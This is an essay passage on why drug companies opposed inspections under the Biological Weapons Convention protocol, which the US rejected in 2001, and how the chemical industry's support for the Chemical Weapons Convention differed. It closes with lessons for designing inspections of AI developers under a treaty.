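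The industry argued that treaty visitors would be different from FDA officers. An FDA officer checks the quality of a known product and works for a government that can prosecute anyone who leaks a trade secret. A treaty team would be looking for signs of weapons and might include a national of a country with competing manufacturers. Drug companies were also more vulnerable than chemical companies, because the most valuable thing in a biological plant may be a production strain, a living organism that took years to develop. A swab or a contaminated sleeve could carry out the few cells needed to grow more of it.

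Companies also worried about their reputations. Under a 1992 agreement between Russia, Britain and the United States, Russian officials toured Pfizer sites in 1994. One was an Indiana plant that the US Army had built during the Second World War to make anthrax bombs and that Pfizer had later used to make antibiotics. The Russians reportedly interpreted what they saw as a sign of hidden military capacity. Fermenters, freeze-dryers and sealed rooms can look suspicious anywhere, and no company wants a foreign government to accuse it of hiding military capacity.

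Finally, the industry doubted that the visits would work. A plant can make vaccine one week and a weapon agent the next, then sterilize the equipment. Because organisms multiply, a small hidden stock matters as much as a large one, so inspectors can't check compliance by adding up tonnage.

Supporters of the protocol had answers to most of this. They proposed managed access and a right for the host to refuse samples. Britain and several other countries ran practice visits at commercial and research sites, and the teams concluded that they could learn something useful without taking confidential information. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the hosts had volunteered and the visitors were not trying to steal anything.

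Supporters of routine visits had the better argument on reputation. PhRMA was more willing to accept investigations of specific suspicions, provided other countries first agreed that there was a case. But such an investigation would carry the stigma of a challenge inspection, which routine visits to many plants would avoid. Supporters also argued that routine visits could be effective without proving a plant innocent, because they only had to make declared plants risky places to hide a weapons program. That would push a cheating state towards secret sites, which cost more and leave other traces.

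On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that more work on it would not help. It argued that the protocol would not catch cheaters and would put business secrets and national security at risk. The industry's opposition mattered, but the government also had its own secrets to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed classified American biodefense projects, including a model of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small germ-production plant that officials had assembled from commercial equipment. Washington considered both legal, but other countries might have disagreed, and routine visits to biodefense sites could have raised the question. The United States refused the only proposed checks among these cases that would have come near a host's current military program.

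The chemical industry had taken the opposite position a few years earlier. Its American trade association helped shape the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied the Senate to ratify it in 1997. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined, and the association estimated that American companies could lose as much as $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. Chemical inspectors could also check tonnages and look for banned products without taking away a company's most valuable asset. The biological protocol offered drug companies no comparable reward for joining.

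AI developers could either support or oppose inspection. An inspector who counts accelerators learns something comparable to a chemical plant's tonnage. An inspector who examines a training run gets close to the weights, which, like a production strain, are small enough to carry in a pocket and can be copied without limit. If the treaty's drafters want the companies' support, they should probably involve them before settling the rules on access, and let companies that accept inspection keep something they would otherwise lose, such as the right to buy chips or sell models abroad.
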